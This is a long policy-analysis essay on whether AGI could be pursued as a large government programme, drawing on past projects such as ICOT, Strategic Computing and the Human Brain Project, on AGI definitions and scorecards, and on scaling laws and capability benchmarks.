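Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and set up a research institute, ICOT, to run it under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi. The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer gives the computer facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. From the rule that all birds have feathers and the fact that a robin is a bird, the computer infers that a robin has feathers. Many such inferences can run at the same time, so ICOT planned a machine with about a thousand processors that would make between 100 million and a billion of them a second. The early plans also promised applications that people could talk to, and machine translation with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy.

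The planners treated intelligence as mainly a matter of making inferences quickly from stored knowledge. But people know an enormous number of ordinary things, such as that a cup pushed off a table will fall and may break, and nobody had a practical way to write them all down. Faster inference did little to solve this problem. ICOT's special hardware also had to compete with ordinary commercial computers, which became faster every year and ran existing software.

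By 1992 ICOT had built machines with hundreds of processors that came close to the lower end of its speed target. It had also designed new programming languages for parallel computers and an automatic theorem prover that helped settle open questions in algebra. Engineers on loan from Japan's electronics companies went back with experience of parallel computing. The ministry then gave the software away because there was little commercial demand for it. The project did reasonably well as an attempt to build a parallel machine for logic, but it did not produce the talking, translating computers that had drawn the world's attention.

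Alarm about the Japanese project helped DARPA win money for Strategic Computing the following year. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the programme, describes how its managers drew it as a pyramid. Chip-making and other shared facilities were at the bottom, with new computer designs above them, AI software above those and military applications at the top. The managers expected advances on each level to make the next level possible. The applications were an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and a robotic vehicle for the Army.

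The AI level depended heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. In the early 1980s a few of these worked well on narrow tasks, such as choosing the parts for a computer order. DARPA hoped for a generic expert system that developers could adapt to different fields. But the rules for one field were of little use in another, and the programs lacked the common sense that specialists use without noticing. The robotic vehicle had a comparable problem with vision, since shadows across a road could confuse the software that looked for the road's edges. More processing power made the calculations faster, but researchers still didn't know which calculations would enable a machine to see.

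Strategic Computing was also poorly managed, which makes it harder to attribute its failure to bad timing. In *Computer technology*, a 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, John Alic emphasises how often the goals changed and repeats the historians' count of at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. After about 1990 the programme was absorbed into a wider government effort on supercomputers and networks. The Japanese project suggests that steadier leadership would not have saved it. Fuchi ran one institute with one technical approach for a decade, and ICOT still ran into the problem of common sense. This supports the independent writer Gwern's conclusion in *ARPA and SCI* that it was too early for many of Strategic Computing's goals.

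Even so, Alic thinks it would be misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure. It supported MOSIS, a service that made small chip orders affordable by putting many researchers' designs on a single silicon wafer. It paid for early parallel supercomputers, although about 90% of those built by its best-known supplier, Thinking Machines, went to federal agencies or defence contractors. It also funded vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon University that contributed to later work on driverless cars. Around the 1991 Gulf War, the military used DART, a logistics planning tool that drew on this line of research. DARPA said that DART had repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI, but that claim deserves some caution because DARPA was judging its own budget.

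Roland and Shiman found that even people who had worked on the programme disagreed about its goals and achievements, although most believed it had made a historic contribution to computing. Someone who thinks the goal was to train people and build up American computing can reasonably call it a success. But the programme didn't come close to the goal DARPA used to obtain the money, and that goal is the relevant one for judging whether AI was ready for a large push towards machine intelligence.

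### The Human Brain Project: from simulation to tools

In January 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project as one of two research "flagships", each expected to receive up to about €1 billion over ten years. Its leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had said in 2009 that a simulation of the human brain was possible within a decade. He planned to build it from the bottom up, by gathering data on the types of neuron and how they connect, then reconstructing the circuits on a supercomputer. He expected brain-like activity to emerge from the reconstructed circuits.

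The state of neuroscience in 2013 gave little reason for confidence in the project. Researchers had fully mapped the nervous system of only one animal, a worm with 302 neurons, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion. They had had the worm's map since 1986 and still couldn't predict its behaviour from it. Supporters could argue that the project would collect the missing data as it went along, much as the genome project had developed its own methods. But geneticists had known what a finished sequence would consist of, while neuroscientists did not agree on how much detail a simulation needed or how to tell whether it was right.

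In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent an open letter to the Commission, and hundreds more later signed it. The immediate cause was a plan to drop cognition research from the core of the project. The signatories also thought the project's approach was too narrow and its management too closed, and they threatened to boycott the project unless the Commission arranged an independent review. A mediation committee under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany, reported in March 2015 and largely agreed with the critics. It recommended that the project adopt new governance, bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience, make more realistic promises and concentrate on tools and data that other researchers could use. At about the same time, the project's board removed Markram and the two other executives from control.

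When the brain project ended in 2023, it had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, two kinds of computer modelled on neurons, and EBRAINS, an online platform for sharing data and models. A French clinical trial was testing whether simulations based on the project's research could help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures. The genome planners had decided from the beginning to develop tools before pursuing their grand goal. The brain project adopted a similar order only after a public revolt, when it had already largely given up its own grand goal.

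### Sarewitz and Nelson's rules

Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar at Arizona State University, and the economist Richard Nelson tried to state in advance which problems yield to technology. Their article appeared in *Nature* in December 2008, and ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* presented it as guidance for officials who decide where to invest. The article compares vaccines, which work almost everywhere, with methods of teaching children to read, which depend so heavily on the setting that researchers don't agree on the best one. As summarised by Steven Hill, in *three rules for technological fixes*, it offers three tests:

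- **Cause and effect:** the technology itself must contain most of what connects the problem to its solution. A vaccine produces immunity whatever the clinic is like.
- **Clear measurement:** people must be able to judge the results by criteria that few of them dispute.
- **A standardised technical core:** research helps most when it improves a technology that already exists and works in much the same way wherever people use it.

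Apollo satisfies all of them. A large enough rocket could get a crew to the Moon, everyone could see whether the crew came back, and engineers had been flying liquid-fuelled rockets for years. The genome project satisfies them for the sequence itself. It relied on a sequencing method that Frederick Sanger's group had published in 1977 and that laboratories everywhere used. The National Research Council's committee suggested checking accuracy by having a separate unit repeat a small part of each group's work. The project satisfies them less well if the goal is medical. The committee expected the genome data to have a major impact on health care, but a sequence doesn't cure anyone, and the path from a gene to a treatment is different for each disease.

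The Fifth Generation project had a clear measure, inferences per second, but making inferences faster did not lead to understanding speech or translating well. Strategic Computing did worse, because its expert systems needed new rules for each field and it had, in Alic's view, few metrics for judging such a mixed programme. Neither programme had a core that it could simply improve. The Human Brain Project had simulation software, but its data came from different species and from laboratories that used different methods, and nobody had shown that a more detailed simulation would explain thought or disease.

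These rules are better used as a warning than as a veto. Sarewitz and Nelson wrote them for social problems, so applying them to research programmes goes beyond their original purpose. The atomic bomb would also have failed the technical core test in early 1942, before the first chain reaction. AI in 2026 comes closer to passing than AI did in 1983, because most leading models share a basic design and training method. But having a standard technology doesn't establish a cause-and-effect link between improving it and reaching AGI.

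### How much five cases can prove

Five programmes are too few to establish a pattern, and they are not independent. Strategic Computing was partly a response to the Fifth Generation project, and planners in both countries shared a view of intelligence that was popular at the time. If that view was wrong, their failures count as little more than one. Apollo also cost about 25 times as much as Strategic Computing, even before adjusting for inflation, so the AI programmes don't show what spending on that scale would have achieved, though it seems unlikely that it would have solved the problem of common sense.

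Famous successes also get more attention than they should. The engineering projects that Levin and Maas use as precedents for AGI all worked, while Strategic Computing appears only in a footnote to their paper. Programmes that governments cancelled early, or considered but never started, are harder still to find, as are fields that were ready for a large push but never got one. Without those fields, we can't tell how often governments miss the right moment.

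Disappointing programmes may also leave poorer records. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, then spent months arguing with their university over who would control its conclusions. A later head of the sponsoring office decided to cancel the contract, reasoning that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and an unfavourable one would help the agency's enemies. The historians lost their funding, but Roland finished the book. They had never obtained full access to the agency's files, and some of their best documents came from former employees' attics and garages. A failed programme with less persistent historians might have no published account.

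Hindsight is a more serious problem. Apollo is easy to call ready because it worked. If astronauts had been unable to function after a few days without gravity, the confidence of Low's group in February 1961 would now look reckless. Documents written before a programme begins offer some protection, because their writers could not know how it would turn out. Two years before the genome project began, its committee separated what was ready from what was not. Sarewitz and Nelson's rules give similar evidence only for the Human Brain Project, which they would have counted against. They were published five years before it began, when the other four programmes were already over.

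All of these programmes had critics, and their objections may be a more useful sign than their number. Eisenhower's advisers questioned Apollo's cost and purpose, and the National Research Council's committee attributed most of the concern about the genome project to its price and its effect on the rest of biology. Neither group of critics argued mainly that the goal was unachievable. Many neuroscientists, however, doubted that the Human Brain Project's method could produce what it promised, and in 1984 leading AI researchers, including Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, warned that expectations for their field were higher than the science justified. This distinction might help a government that is considering an AI programme, but it too comes from cases whose outcomes are known. A fair test would be to give assessors planning papers, with the names removed, from many programmes, including forgotten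 ones, and ask them to predict which had succeeded.

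## A clear goal and a list of the problems that remain

Levin and Maas propose six criteria, the first of which is a list of sub-problems that add up to AGI. To write this list, researchers would need a goal as clear as detonating an atomic bomb or landing on the Moon.

Solving every problem on the list should be enough to reach the goal. That condition is hard to meet, because a list can contain only real problems and still leave one out, as the production plans for the atomic bomb left out implosion. Levin and Maas accept that no roadmap will be perfect, but want one good enough for managers to see which problems depend on which. In 2020 they thought researchers had probably not yet formulated many of the key questions. People could describe what AGI would do, but not the mechanisms that would let it do so.

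### Goals that compare machines with people

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", referring to OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions, according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester. Forrester agrees with Huang in its title but thinks his claim was closer to marketing than measurement. It also criticises Marcus, who helped write *A Definition of AGI*, for switching to a different list of ten requirements, several of which it considers closer to superintelligence. All three were discussing the same model, and a programme manager would have had no agreed way to choose between their views.

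Part of the trouble, as Aguilera Briones points out, is that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what working conditions. He would also ask who wrote the definition, what they stand to gain from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it.

A definition that is easy to check can still be a poor research goal. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, cites a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, which an accountant could verify. *A Definition of AGI* rejects such tests because a narrow technology can also make large profits, as the iPhone did.

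Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to make the human comparison more exact. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* grades systems by how well they perform and how widely. A "Competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. At each level a system is either narrow or general. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) places the general systems of about 2024 at the "Emerging" level, below Competent.

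The percentiles are precise, but a manager can't use them until someone has chosen the tasks and tested skilled adults on each. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise the scheme for treating generality as all or nothing and propose five degrees instead. With only two degrees, a programme could extend a system from ten kinds of work to a hundred and record no progress.

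*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at DeepMind (2026), later supplied much of the missing procedure. It divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, learning, memory and reasoning. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. An outside party would audit the tasks and the results. The evaluators would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed in each faculty.

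A manager could check a target such as "above the human median in all ten" in this way if the tests existed. Burnell and colleagues show results only for imaginary systems and consider existing tests inadequate. In March 2026 Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new ones. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, named the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing, so researchers still had to work out how to measure learning, attention, social cognition, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning.

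### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, scores AI systems on ten broad abilities. It takes these from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points and is divided into narrower skills with sample tasks. Graders judge by hand whether a system can do each kind of task, using the best tests available at the time. A system that can do all of them scores 100% and counts as AGI.

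| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

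The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, but three of the ten abilities did not improve, which a manager who watched only the total would have missed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets exceptional performance in one ability hide the complete absence of another. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in the tenth averages 90%. If graders instead multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, the same system would get zero.

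Hendrycks and his co-authors largely concede the point. They note that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. A programme could therefore require a minimum score in every ability. It would still need to appoint the graders, because the method relies on their judgement and different people can reach different scores. The equal weights are also only one of many reasonable choices.

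Of the goals that compare machines with people, this one comes closest to what a manager needs, because it shows both what is missing and how much. But a government using it now would have to grade current models, since GPT-5 dates from August 2025.

### The objection that AGI is too vague, and a narrower target

The AI Now Institute thinks people should not base policy on AGI at all. It regards AGI as an idea so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other aim, and complains that AGI's promoters no longer have to explain how the technology would solve a given problem. It also considers most available measures narrow, vague and self-serving. Closed-ended exam questions, for example, are a poor guide to whether a system could find a cure for cancer.

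This is a serious objection to AGI as the goal of a public programme. If officials can keep redefining the goal, nobody can show that the programme has failed or say when it should stop. The objection is weaker against a programme that commits to one published test, and weaker still against a narrower goal.

OpenAI has set itself such a goal, an automated AI researcher. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave two dates, which The Information reported as September 2026 for systems that do AI research at the level of an intern and March 2028 for more advanced research. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern level. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

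A manager could turn that into a test by collecting such tasks, timing skilled researchers on them and counting how many the system completes. The definition doesn't specify a pass mark or how much human help is allowed. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so whether the system passes could depend on whether such help is allowed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the company's usage figures as a measure of how much work it hands to AI agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

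The goal for March 2028 is less specific. OpenAI describes a system that can advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) under human supervision, but again gives no pass mark. An outside body could set one by giving the system and a team of researchers the same unpublished questions and the same computing power, then asking reviewers to judge the results without knowing which came from the system.

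The narrower goal therefore answers the charge of vagueness reasonably well, provided that someone other than the developer judges whether it has been met. But it is a different goal from AGI. *A Definition of AGI* has a separate category, "Recursive AI", for a system that conducts all of AI research and development without human input, and allows that some strategically important kinds of AI may arrive before AGI and others after it. OpenAI's supervised researcher would fall short even of Recursive AI. A government that wanted AGI would be betting that the automated researcher could solve whatever problems remained.

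### Are ideas missing?

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, think the remaining work is mostly "business-as-usual research and engineering". Adam Khoja is one of the co-authors of *A Definition of AGI*, which lists five barriers:

- abstract reasoning
- an intuitive grasp of physics
- memory for places and routes
- hallucinations, where a model states things it has made up
- continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training

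Khoja has since estimated a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028. That threshold is a little lenient, because a system could reach 95 with only half marks for storing memories.

Others believe the field still lacks basic ideas. The best known is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that machines need to learn how the physical world works. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, lists six problems: hierarchical planning (breaking a large aim into smaller ones), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It claims language models have made no progress on any of them.

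The AI Now Institute reports that 76% of the nearly 500 researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This doesn't quite contradict Khoja and Hiscott, who expect further research as well as larger models. Their view is harder to reconcile with another result, that 84% thought the neural networks behind today's large models were insufficient. But the survey appeared in March 2025, and a lot has happened since.

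The scores in *A Definition of AGI* count against the stronger claims on both sides. GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning about new problems, and GPT-5 scored seven out of ten. GPT-5 also earned the one point available for planning, on exercises such as fitting three cities and a meeting into a 14-day trip. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that there has been no progress, although planning a holiday is much easier than planning a year of research. But GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. Neither model earned any of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, so the pessimists' view of this part of reliability had some support in 2025.

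Continual learning appears on both lists, and much of the dispute depends on it. A model normally stops changing when its training ends, so if a user explains a company's filing system to it on Monday, it has to read the explanation again on Tuesday. Developers work around this by letting models take very long inputs or search stored documents. Hendrycks and his co-authors call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think long inputs are expensive to process and fail on work that depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that a component that keeps adjusting the model as it works might be a solution.

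If that component is an engineering job, Khoja and Hiscott could well be right. In *Continual Learning*, Henning draws the opposite conclusion from the same zero, that with no measurable progress, nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. The zero is consistent with both views, because it would be the same whether the solution was one year away or thirty. But it means that a government can't yet estimate the cost of this item by extending a trend.

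An automated researcher might find the missing idea. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, finds this very implausible. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he doubts that a system without a child's basic ability to learn could discover an algorithm that people have failed to find for most of a century. The system may not need that ability itself, since the people who designed AlphaGo could not play Go nearly as well as it does. But a long research project also needs someone to remember what has failed and why. If human supervisors have to do that, the automated researcher will speed up the search less than its promoters hope.

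### Measuring whether the list is settled

A government could find out how far experts agree by asking them separately. It would recruit several dozen researchers from companies, universities and rival schools of thought, and have each list the problems that stand between present systems and a stated goal. Each would also say what would count as solving each problem, and whether solving them all would be enough to reach the goal. The last answer matters most, because Levin and Maas want a list of problems that, if all solved, would achieve the goal.

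Agreement between two lists is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across the two. If continual learning is the only item shared by the five barriers in *A Definition of AGI* and the six problems in the forum post, the overlap is one in ten. If hallucinations also count as a reliability problem, and a grasp of physics counts as the same item as learning from video, the overlap is three in eight. Because the result depends on how items are matched, the organisers would have to publish their matching rules before they saw the answers.

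They should also report company employees' views separately, since their employers benefit from a short list. Even broad agreement can be wrong. The planners of the 1980s programmes in Japan and the United States shared a theory of intelligence that misled them.

The government could then keep the list as a public register and watch how it changes. Each item would have a test fixed in advance, and the government would remove the item only after outside evaluators confirmed that a system had passed on tasks its developers had never seen. For continual learning, the evaluators might teach a system an office procedure, give it three weeks of other work, and then ask it to carry out the procedure without seeing the instructions again. A workaround that passed the test would be good enough for most programmes, whatever it showed about intelligence.

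The number of items alone is a poor measure of progress. The wartime physicists' list of problems grew when they understood uranium separation well enough to split it into questions about barriers and magnets. It also grew when the discovery of plutonium-240 revealed a problem they had missed. The register should record these two kinds of addition separately, and count how many old items are removed for each newly discovered one.

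It should also divide the subject the same way throughout. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a separate faculty, while *A Definition of AGI* spreads it across several abilities. An official who switched from one scheme to the other might think researchers had discovered a new problem.

Dated targets from laboratories are the easiest evidence to collect. For each one, an official would record the exact wording on the day of the announcement, the due date, the test and the examiner. OpenAI's entry would show one target met on time, by its own measurements, and another due in March 2028. One success is little evidence, especially as companies can choose not to publish targets they expect to miss. Laboratories could address this by registering their targets with an outside body in advance. OpenAI still has time to do this for its automated researcher, and to agree on a pass mark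 before it knows the result.

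## Whether computing and money buy predictable progress

A government that knows which problems remain must still decide what to buy. For that it needs an estimate of the production function, Levin and Maas's second criterion, which describes how much progress a given mix of inputs would produce. With this estimate, a planner could divide a budget sensibly between chips, data and research on better methods, and could work out roughly what ten times the money would achieve before spending it.

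Given the computing and money that go into a language model, researchers can forecast well how accurately it will predict text, but they can forecast much less reliably what it will be able to do, which is what a national programme would be paying for.

### How prediction error falls

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its prediction error, or loss, is low when it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows:

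L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute (the total arithmetic used to train the model) and C₀ is a constant. The formula assumes that developers divide the compute well between a larger model and more text.

The loss falls very regularly but very slowly as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a drop of 11%. A thousandfold increase lowers the loss by 29%, and halving it would take about a million times the original compute.

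Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to level off eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that includes this limit:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **L** is the loss at the end of training.
- **N** is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
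- **D** is the number of tokens in the training text.
- **E** is the loss that would remain for an ideal model, since text is partly unpredictable.
- **A/N^α** is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- **B/D^β** is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of training.
- **A, B, α and β** are constants that researchers estimate from experiments.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly outperformed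 Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with the same compute on 300 billion tokens.

The Chinchilla paper's advice was sound, but some constants in its formula were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting software had stopped too early. The published constants implied about 70 tokens for each parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla itself used.

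Under the corrected constants, Gopher's limited size added about 0.05 to its loss and its limited training text added about 0.13, so the next spending should have gone to data. Levin and Maas want a production function to give planners this kind of answer.

Relying on a mistaken scaling law can be expensive. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching from the scaling law published in 2020 to the one published in 2022 was equivalent to having 1.75 times the compute for a model the size of GPT-2, and 4 times for one the size of Google's PaLM. A government that followed the best published law in 2021 to build a PaLM-sized model could have bought four times as many chips as it needed.

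The choice of formula also changes the forecast. The corrected formula predicts that using ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by less than 3%, while the 2020 formula predicts 11%. The two formulas were fitted to results on different text, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but most of the gap comes from the floor E, the part of the loss that no amount of spending removes. Ten times the compute would remove about a third of the loss above that floor.

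Extending a scaling curve far beyond the experiments it was fitted to is risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula describes the models used to fit it well, but its predictions for larger models get worse as the gap in compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models rather than universal theorems.

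Finding the curve also takes skill. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, looked for it in models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, varying settings such as the learning rate. They saw no curve when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size. It became visible with 64 combinations, but was accurate only with 256. A state laboratory that bought the same chips as a leading company would not automatically get the same predictability.

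### Reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use

Developers now also put a great deal of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU is one AI chip) studying how performance grows. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

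R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_half/C)^k)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R₀ is the share it solved before this training, and R_max is the share it would approach with unlimited compute. C_half is the compute at which it has made half the possible gain, and k sets how steep the curve is.

In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run correctly predicted the next 50,000. The performance ceiling depended on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. If that estimate is right, no budget would have taken the less precise version past 52%. Some methods that looked better in small runs did worse in large ones.

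This is a real prediction of ability made in advance, but a narrow one, because the test problems came from the same collection of mathematics problems as the training set. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried a harder prediction. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Their predictions held up well in mathematics but were much less reliable for coding and planning.

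They also compared the S-shaped curve with one that rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. The two were often almost impossible to tell apart over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, a run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the steady rise, while a run that included some coding problems levelled off. The early results would have given an official no good way to predict which would happen. Doubling compute is also a much smaller increase than the tenfold or larger jump that Levin and Maas have in mind.

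Developers can also use more compute when people run a model, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. Before reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues' model solved 3.8% of the problems in a puzzle called BoxNet with one attempt at each, and 34% with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved 9.9% and 51%. Extra attempts help only if someone can pick out the correct one, which is easy for a puzzle with a checkable answer but hard for a research plan.

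Training can also reduce how much a model gains from repeated attempts. On many mathematics tests, reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems it could solve in 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that training had concentrated the model on fewer approaches to each problem, sometimes making it less likely to try a rare approach that would have worked.

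Figures from commercial models are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The better model scored higher in less time, but the comparison does not show how much Astra would gain from another half hour.

### The gap between prediction error and ability

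The laws for prediction error are not enough to predict progress in useful work, because lower loss does not always bring the same improvement. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to predict, or showed no trend.

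Small differences in the experiment could change the pattern. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one research group's models but improved steadily in another's. The groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training collections seemed better for a task.

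Ability may still be predictable despite these results. Some trends were missing only because the models were too similar, and Lourie, Hu and Cho allow that better methods may solve the problem. Lourie and Cho's later work on small models relies on a more encouraging finding by other researchers, that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they were trained on the same text. But developers keep changing the text to improve it. Even if they knew that two models would be equally capable, they still wouldn't know how capable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

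### Measuring ability directly

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and is meant to reduce the irregularity of single tests. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, it draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each AI model. A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability, using results from AI models that took several of the same tests. The units are arbitrary. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distance between scores has meaning. Epoch also recalculates the whole index when it adds results, which can shift old scores by a few points.

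These are some of the models that held the top score, in Epoch AI's table of early September 2026:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed point |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
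| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* dates the acceleration to April 2024 and puts the rise at about 8 points a year before then and 15 afterwards.

The faster trend has held up so far. Extending it from GPT-5.2 Pro at 15 points a year gives a score of about 166 for September 2026, and Epoch lists GPT-6 Astra, released that month, at 167. Extending the earlier rate from GPT-4 would have given about 154. The best score hardly rose in the year to February 2024, so an official using such an index then might have decided that progress was stalling just before it sped up.

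A more basic limitation for a planner is that the index tracks ability over time, while a production function has to relate ability to what developers put in. During those years companies bought more chips, improved their methods and collected better data all at once, so a steady gain of 14 points a year does not show how many points a government would gain by spending ten times as much next year.

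METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more intuitive unit, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It estimates this by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and running AI models on the same tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to about a fifth.

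The table implied that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), found that the length of task that models complete 80% of the time doubled every 4.2 months. Over a year, the first rate gives a seventeenfold increase and the second about a sevenfold increase.

METR has also run out of long tasks. A model's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so measuring it requires tasks that the model often fails. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A planner can't tell from that result whether progress has continued at the same rate, slowed or accelerated.

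Ordinary benchmarks reach their limits in a similar way. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems run by Epoch. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 73.2%, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by Vellum, an AI software company. Epoch then declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer tell the strongest models apart.

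The problems changed in between, because in June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The improvement is far too large for the corrections to explain, but errors on that scale could easily distort a smaller difference. If some official answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score below 100% and seem to have reached a ceiling.

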